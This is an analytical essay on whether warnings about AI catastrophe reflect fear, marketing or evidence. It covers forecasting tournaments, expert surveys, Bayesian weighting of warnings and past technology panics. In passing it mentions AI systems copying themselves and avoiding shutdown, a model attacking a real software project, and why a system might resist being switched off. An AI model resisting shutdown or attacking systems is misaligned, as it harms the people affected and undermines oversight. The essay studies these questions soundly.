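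Confessing to a danger can also win trust. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people who admit the weaknesses of their case are more persuasive, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. Its main example is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. But the columnist calls the evidence unsettling, because Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems. The companies that make those systems can check whether the flaws exist, so Anthropic's motives hardly matter for that warning.

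The alarm probably helps AI companies in some ways and hurts them in others, and nobody has measured the balance. Self-interest is easier to see in the remedies that companies propose. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát*, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for AI standards, says the companies want to write the criteria for safety audits and choose the auditors themselves. If he is right, officials have good reason to refuse that arrangement, but not to conclude that the systems are safe.

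### The charge of distraction

The other complaint comes mostly from people who distrust the AI industry and want more regulation of it. In a 2026 article for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball lists harms AI already causes, including misinformation, the theft of creative work and lost jobs. He worries most about the power that society's infatuation with AI gives to a few companies. The linguist Emily Bender told him that people inside the industry are too readily believed, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while the press ignores critics or labels them "sceptics". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that if governments regulate "a future fantasy", they will give up on governing the technology they have.

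This argument is strongest when applied to who gets a hearing. The people trying to build superintelligence seem to be the obvious experts on it, but when the subject is software that rejects job applicants unfairly, the applicants, their lawyers and their unions have at least as good a claim to speak. Focusing on superintelligence can therefore give AI companies more influence, even if nobody planned it. A future catastrophe also has no victims who can sue today.

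Many people have argued that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from nearer harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, tries to answer it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords didn't rule out a catastrophe but thought that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks. That paper also complains that both sides of the debate neglect poorer countries, where misinformation might do more damage. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds a commercial motive to the charge of distraction. It argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the fantasy hides the real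 damage.

Calling the alarm a distraction, though, assumes that the risk is too small to deserve the attention it gets. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, few people would think that governments were giving it too much attention, whereas almost any attention would be wasted if the chance were negligible. Bender and Stilgoe can reply that they have other reasons to think superintelligence is a fantasy, but then their case depends on those reasons, and the complaint about distraction adds little to it.

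Critics also claim that talk of extinction leaves less attention for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this effect in legislation and mostly didn't find it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-off is possible, since removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but anyone can look up the bills. A bigger problem is that these few examples can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

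### Three experiments with headlines

The best test so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

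They divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about one subject, either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across the three subjects.

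Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Because this question might mix up an effect's likelihood with its impact, Hoes and Gilardi asked about the two separately in the second experiment. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings of AI's immediate harms.

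| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracts people, these numbers should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to account for some looking significant by chance. After that adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 is the study's best evidence for distraction, but its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall also didn't recur in the third experiment, whose figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

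The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took existential harm to mean the literal end of humanity.

These results are good evidence that reading a frightening headline doesn't make people stop caring about biased software. But participants can rate every danger as serious, while newspapers and foundations have to choose among dangers because their space and money are limited. The experiments also compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In practice, an editor may run a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, and readers who never see the second story can't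 be worried by it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. Stilgoe's worry about regulators remains plausible but unproven. Researchers could test whether warnings distract institutions by counting news stories, grants and witnesses at hearings before and after a wave of warnings.

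### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Suppose a heating engineer tells a customer that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and offers to sell her a new one. The money he would make from the sale doesn't affect whether the boiler is leaking. If she concludes from his motive that the boiler must be safe, she commits the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

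She would still be sensible to ask someone who doesn't sell boilers. She can't see carbon monoxide, so she is relying on the engineer's word, and his commission is a reason to trust it less. If he hands her a meter and she reads it herself, she doesn't need to trust him as much, so his commission matters less. A speaker's motive is a reason to doubt what they say, but it matters less the more the listener can check the claim.

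It would be a mistake to answer Carlsmith's premises by asking who paid for them, but it is fair to ask what Evan Hubinger gains from his estimate of more than 10%, because most people can't check it.

Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. His answer is that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. A few paragraphs later he returns to motives anyway, saying that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and comparing their movement to a cult. A reader can at least dispute his claim about goals, for instance by pointing out that a chess program isn't alive but still beats people.

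Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also thinks that fears of extinction are unrealistic, handles the question better. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists ways people benefit from alarm. It attracts investors and attention, can burden competitors, and lets a company or a legislator play the saviour. He also describes how someone could become an alarmist without planning to. A researcher makes a mild remark about danger, gets praised, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with what she has said. Ng adds that other people's motives are hard to guess, acknowledges that he strongly favours open-source AI, and concludes that arguments about substance should matter most.

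### Motives for staying calm

Anyone who discounts warnings because of motive has to discount reassurance in the same way. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so strict rules on AI could cost him money. Jensen Huang, who thinks there have been too many warnings about AI, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI systems run on. A safety researcher's career may depend on people believing in the danger, and the career and fortune of an engineer with shares in an AI company depend on people not being too alarmed. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they do mean that their opinions shouldn't settle the question.

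Hope and the wish not to worry are harder to spot than financial motives because they leave no record of payment. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes motivated scepticism, in which people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe what they want to believe, but whether it forces them to believe what they don't. In one study he cites, students put more effort into attacking arguments about gun control and affirmative action when they disagreed with them, and those who knew most about politics were the most prone to this. An expert who badly wants AI to be safe may therefore be better than a layperson at finding faults in arguments that it is unsafe.

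People also treat the worst thing they have lived through as the worst that can happen. Residents of flood plains have refused even heavily subsidised flood insurance, partly because they judge future floods by those they remember. Nobody has an extinction to remember, so the same habit could lead people to underestimate that risk. Yudkowsky adds that detailed reassurances can be too comforting. Suppose somebody says that AI is safe because of five safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working. If all five have to work, the chance that they do is only 59%. The reassurance is excellent if any one of them would be enough, so it is worth asking how many are needed.

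Yudkowsky's own history shows how hope can mislead. At first, he expected more benefits from AI than from any other future technology and felt no anxiety about it. After studying it in more detail, he still expected the benefits but worried more about AI than about other future technologies. He has since built a career on that worry, so the test applies to him as well.

His main advice is to show that people have their facts wrong before explaining why they made the mistake. A critic can call a novel about an asteroid strike childish and apocalyptic, but that isn't evidence about how often asteroids hit the Earth. He also warns that people who learn about biases tend to find them in their opponents, and so become slower to change their own minds.

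### What a warning is worth

How much should a warning change a listener's mind? Suppose, using invented figures, that she thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real. An expert would warn her 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't.

Imagine 10,000 situations like this. In 100 of them the danger is real, and the expert gives a warning in 80. In the other 9,900 there is no danger, but the expert still gives a warning in 1,980. The listener has heard a warning, so she is in one of 2,060 situations, and the danger is real in 80 of those:

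80 ÷ 2,060 ≈ 4%.

One warning from a fairly reliable expert has made the danger four times as likely, but it is still unlikely.

Now suppose that five such experts warn her, and that each formed an opinion without knowing what the others thought. If the danger is real, all five will give a warning 0.8⁵ of the time, or in about 32.8 of the 100 situations. If it isn't, they will all do so 0.2⁵ of the time, or in about 3.2 of the 9,900. The probability of danger is now

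32.8 ÷ (32.8 + 3.2) ≈ 91%.

But if the other four experts only repeated what the first one said, she has learned nothing new from them, and the probability is still 4%. Most real cases fall in between. The later warnings might come from colleagues who have heard most of the same evidence as the first expert. If the first warning multiplies the odds by 4 and each later one multiplies them by only 1.2, five warnings bring the probability to about 8%.

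She also needs to know how many experts looked into the danger and gave no warning. If ten independent experts looked and only five warned of it, the other five would cancel out those warnings and her estimate would return to 1%. News reports rarely include the experts who looked and weren't worried.

A newspaper reader in September 2026 might have counted five warnings about AI within about a week. According to GZERO Media, Jacob Coxon's resignation post came first and Hubinger agreed with it. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for safeguards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported his proposal. These shouldn't be treated as five independent warnings, because Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all worked at Anthropic. They still amount to more than one, since those who spoke later weren't necessarily copying those who spoke first. Musk, for example, had signed an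 open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

Calm spreads between people too. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, smoke began to come under the door of a room where people were waiting. People who were alone left to report it 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only 10% of the time. Each person was looking at the others to find out whether there was an emergency. People in an AI laboratory may likewise seem calm partly because their colleagues do.

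Motive and cost affect the calculation by changing how often someone would warn of danger when there was none. The table starts from 1% each time.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Someone who profits from alarm | 80% | 60% | 1.3% |
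| Someone who would give a warning whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Someone who pays heavily for speaking | 20% | 1% | 17% |

Someone who would lose a lot by speaking out usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real. Hardly anyone would accept that loss over nothing, so a warning from them is much stronger evidence than one from someone who loses nothing by giving it. Their silence, though, is only weak evidence that there is no danger. If the whistleblowers were right that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees from raising concerns, outsiders couldn't learn much from most employees' silence.

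It isn't always obvious how much someone gives up by issuing a warning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthony Ha of TechCrunch thought Coxon differed from executives who talk about risk because he gave up his job over it. Big Technology replies that speaking out against AI companies can make a good career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. The sacrifice should be judged by the losses and gains the person expected beforehand. Someone who resigns without knowing whether anyone will notice has taken a larger risk than someone who already has a publisher.

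A speaker's tone should affect how much weight a warning gets only if it helps to separate real dangers from imaginary ones. It usually doesn't help much, because some people sound frightened about everything and an executive with media training can sound calm about anything. Suppose an engineer is close to tears over something she found in her own tests, and she gives up her shares to talk about it. Her warning deserves more weight than warnings from five calm executives who have read her post and have shares to sell.

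## Whether worried experts forecast worse

A warning deserves more weight when it comes from someone whose past predictions were usually right. If fear distorts judgement as badly as its critics say, people who worry about AI should make worse forecasts than people who don't, at least on questions that now have answers.

Researchers have begun to test whether worried experts forecast worse, but only indirectly, because they recorded how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not how afraid they were. If the people with high estimates turned out to forecast poorly, fear would be one of several possible explanations.

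### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants argued in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about distant events.

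Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully. They find it easier to explain if people look for support for what they already think, especially when no event will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

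This is the tournament's best evidence that worry distorts judgement, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it is far more capable than people should predict an ordinary 2024 and a dangerous 2080, and would be right if the danger is real. Misjudging colleagues' opinions doesn't mean misjudging AI. The superforecasters were also about as stubborn as the experts. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments and often waited days for a reply.

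The people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this skill put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. That group was just five people, though, and nobody knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future. Superforecasters did better at it mainly because they predicted one another well, which may only show that they talk to each other a lot.

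### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were more surprised. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

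| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

But experts also overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and superforecasters predicted 32 times as much. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate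 on climate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Most people in either group would have done at least as well by assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks.

The first test did not support the claim that worried people forecast worse, or the claim that they forecast better. It used thirty-eight questions, which are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

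### Why accuracy about AI progress is weak evidence about extinction

The experts were less wrong about AI, but this is weaker evidence for trusting them on extinction than four independent results would be. All four AI results in the table reflect how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who expected that one development would have done better on all of them.

Expecting powerful AI is also only one step towards expecting a catastrophe. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar gives the answers of those who replied:

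| Chance of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

On these figures, a superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise her estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement on other questions, such as whether AI systems would have a reason to harm people and whether people would stop them in time. An AI system's score in a mathematics contest is almost no help in answering those questions.

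The superforecasters' earlier successes don't settle whether worried experts forecast worse. They earned their reputation on short-range questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. A forecaster with that habit would score well for years but be badly wrong if something unprecedented happened, which is the problem with track records that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Some forecasters with excellent records are also more worried than the median superforecaster. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus as examples, but admitted that such a small sample proves little.

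### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Neither group was a random sample. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI.

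The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even some of this small change came from outside the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

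In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a misunderstanding. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100.

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The two groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as widespread misery or the loss of half the population, the worried group's median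 was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the gap between 20% and 0.12% is therefore a disagreement about timing, and about whether a disaster would mean extinction or something less severe.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by roughly 5%, to about 21.5.

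The two groups started from different premises: the sceptics from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026 is closer to the evidence they wanted than anything available in 2023, although the system didn't copy itself or resist being shut down.

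None of this looks much like a dispute between frightened people and calm ones. The sceptics weren't relaxed about risk, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the institute doesn't rule out that forecasters had motives other than following the evidence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because they trust those peers to notice new evidence, or because they don't want to disagree with them.

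### How the question changes the answer

Surveys reach many more experts, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

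The second question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so that scenario can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Critics of fear would recognise this effect, because people also give too much weight to vivid dangers. The answers show that many researchers had no settled number in mind, so a headline about what "the median AI researcher" believes depends partly on which question the writer picked.

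The format of the answer also affects forecasts. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute guessed that this would affect experts less because most of them had already thought about the subject. Even a much smaller effect could still change their estimates a great deal.

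The definition of a catastrophe can make an even larger difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. Even with sensible, affordable measures, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

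These numbers sound far more alarming than the tournament's partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while the tournament's experts were thinking about some 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that every year. They also averaged the experts' answers, which lets a few very high estimates pull up the result, whereas the tournament reported medians. They warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually concerned, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty.

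The newest figures for a catastrophe on the tournament's scale come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked panellists to imagine two futures. AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 in the slow one, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

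| Who gave the estimate | What would have to happen | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes over 10% of humanity to die within five years | 0.35% | 12% |
| LEAP experts in 2026, if progress is slow | The same | 0.08% | 2% |
| LEAP experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 1% | 10% |
| Delphi experts in 2025, on dangerous AI capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21.5% | Not asked |

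The 2026 panel's forecasts suggest that worried people aren't the only ones who take AI seriously. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, while experts gave 62%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society more than experts had over the previous nine months. The two groups now nearly agree on when most of the panel will accept that AGI exists. If that happens this century, the median date is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

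Both may still be underestimating progress. In April 2026 the best AI system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. Experts predicted that by the end of the year the best system would achieve the same rate on tasks that take 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

Professional forecasters can also make mistakes with wording. The institute had to revise its first LEAP report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found a mistake in how it had presented a question asking panellists to predict other panellists' answers.

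### Whether worry comes from knowledge

Some safety researchers think sceptics disagree with them because they haven't read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas from safety research. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, though it is central to Carlsmith's argument. The better people knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

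Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. This is plausible for the off switch, because people who have read about safety know why a system might resist being switched off. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so knowing about it accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. People who know many astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but this isn't evidence that astrology is true.

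About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been keener to reply. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the respondents can't be neatly divided into believers and sceptics.

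Field also had each expert read one of four texts. One was a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was an ordinary news story that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much, and the differences between their effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Each text had fewer than 30 readers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a frightening story easily sways experts.

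Selection makes the opinions of safety researchers especially hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI students think the risk is high before they have studied it, and half of those 100 go into safety research, along with 5% of the other 900. The field then has 50 worried members and 45 others. In a survey, 53% of safety researchers would say the risk is high, compared with 10% of all the students, even though none of them has studied it yet.

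The same selection happens elsewhere in AI. A student who thinks advanced AI will be wonderful is more likely to help build it, and one who thinks it is impossible may study something else. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical even of the experts who signed up. Selection is a good reason not to judge the risk by how many safety researchers are worried, but it can't show that they are wrong. People who fear earthquakes may be more likely to become seismologists, but seismologists still know more about earthquakes than the rest of us.

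### Anxious people and AI

The most direct way to test whether fear lies behind the forecasts would be to give AI experts and forecasters a standard personality test and see whether the anxious or pessimistic ones gave higher estimates of the risk from AI. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Temperament and background beliefs probably affect how ordinary people feel about AI. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of Americans, found that most people rejected the gloomiest statements about AI. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, lonely people and those who were more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and low mood, tended to have less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that Matthew Billet and colleagues found that beliefs about the end of the world are common among Americans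 and influence how they respond to global threats. Experts who have spent years studying AI know much more about it, and temperament and background beliefs might affect them less.

In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. General pessimism could explain this, as could a habit of choosing larger numbers for anything unlikely, or a belief that civilisation is fragile, which could be right.

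In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers noticed that the sceptics answered emails more readily and met more of their deadlines, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. A reader of the tournament results guessed that worried people were also more neurotic. These are all guesses, and openness suggests curiosity more than fear.

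People can worry about catastrophe and still be optimistic about AI in general. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, which made them more optimistic than the public. A few weeks later, the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century if progress was rapid.

Suppose someone did the missing study and found that anxious forecasters put the risk of extinction at 5% and placid ones at 0.1%. That would show that temperament affects the estimates, but not which group's estimates are less accurate, since placid people might be underestimating a real danger. Researchers would have to compare the two groups' accuracy on questions with known answers. The tournament's participants could take the personality test now, and researchers could make the comparison in 2030, when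 the next large set of questions will have answers.

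## How past alarms about technology turned out

People have raised alarms about new technology for centuries, and both sides of the AI debate appeal to that history. Sceptics list things that once frightened people and now seem harmless, such as novels and radio. People who worry about AI answer with products that went on killing for decades after the first warnings. For example, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Both lists are largely accurate, but each side chose examples that suited it.

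### Printing, radio and comics

Church officials feared that printing would spread heresy, and this proved to be one of its main effects. About sixty years after Gutenberg's Bible, printers spread Martin Luther's ideas across Germany, and more than a century of religious conflict followed. This makes printing a poor example of a false alarm, though sceptics often cite it first and few people now wish it had never been invented.

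The later examples support the sceptics more. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes eighteenth-century fears that "reading mania" led to recklessness and immorality. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped to bring in laws restricting comics, but teenagers remained aggressive, and critics later blamed television and video games.

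Orben, a psychologist, thinks these panics recur in a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people blame it for some change in society that already worries them.
2. Politicians win credit for standing up to it, and ask scientists to find out what it does.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
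4. Before they reach a clear answer, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

If she is right, public alarm about a popular new technology is weak evidence of harm. But her account also weakens the sceptics' list of past alarms, because a fear can come to seem silly without evidence having refuted it. People stopped worrying about radio largely because television arrived, not because anyone had shown that radio was safe.

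Nearly all of Orben's examples also concern what children do in their spare time. The alarm over comics, for instance, was not about physical hazards such as explosions or pollution. The cycle is a good reason to be wary of claims that chatbots are ruining a generation, but it is much less relevant to whether an AI system could help someone make a virus.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, compiled the best-known list of missed alarms, cases where early warnings of real harm were not acted on in time. All the case studies in the first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) were of this kind. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The second volume tried to provide such examples.

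For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their contribution to that volume, Hansen and Tickner searched books, papers and websites and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk wasn't there. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

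| False alarm | What US officials did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant extra corn in case the disease destroyed much of the crop again | The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population | The epidemic never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the sweetener | It causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to apply to people |
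| Food irradiation | Were slow to allow it | Reviews found that irradiated food is safe |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. They thought the evidence was still unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

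Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, which is about 5%, if every unsettled case is counted as not being a false alarm. If we count only those four and the 29 or so cases where the risk turned out to be real, false alarms make up about 12%. Neither figure can be applied to alarms in general, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample.

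The definition also excludes some harmful scares. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a study of how fear affects society should include the scare.

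In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases themselves, building on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). They admit that other researchers might sort them differently. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, wasn't neutral either. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter in the same volume, blames opposition to the precautionary principle on vested interests and on scientists who are too attached to old ways of thinking. The critics who called the 88 cases false alarms also had their own commitments, and Hansen and Tickner at least published their criteria.

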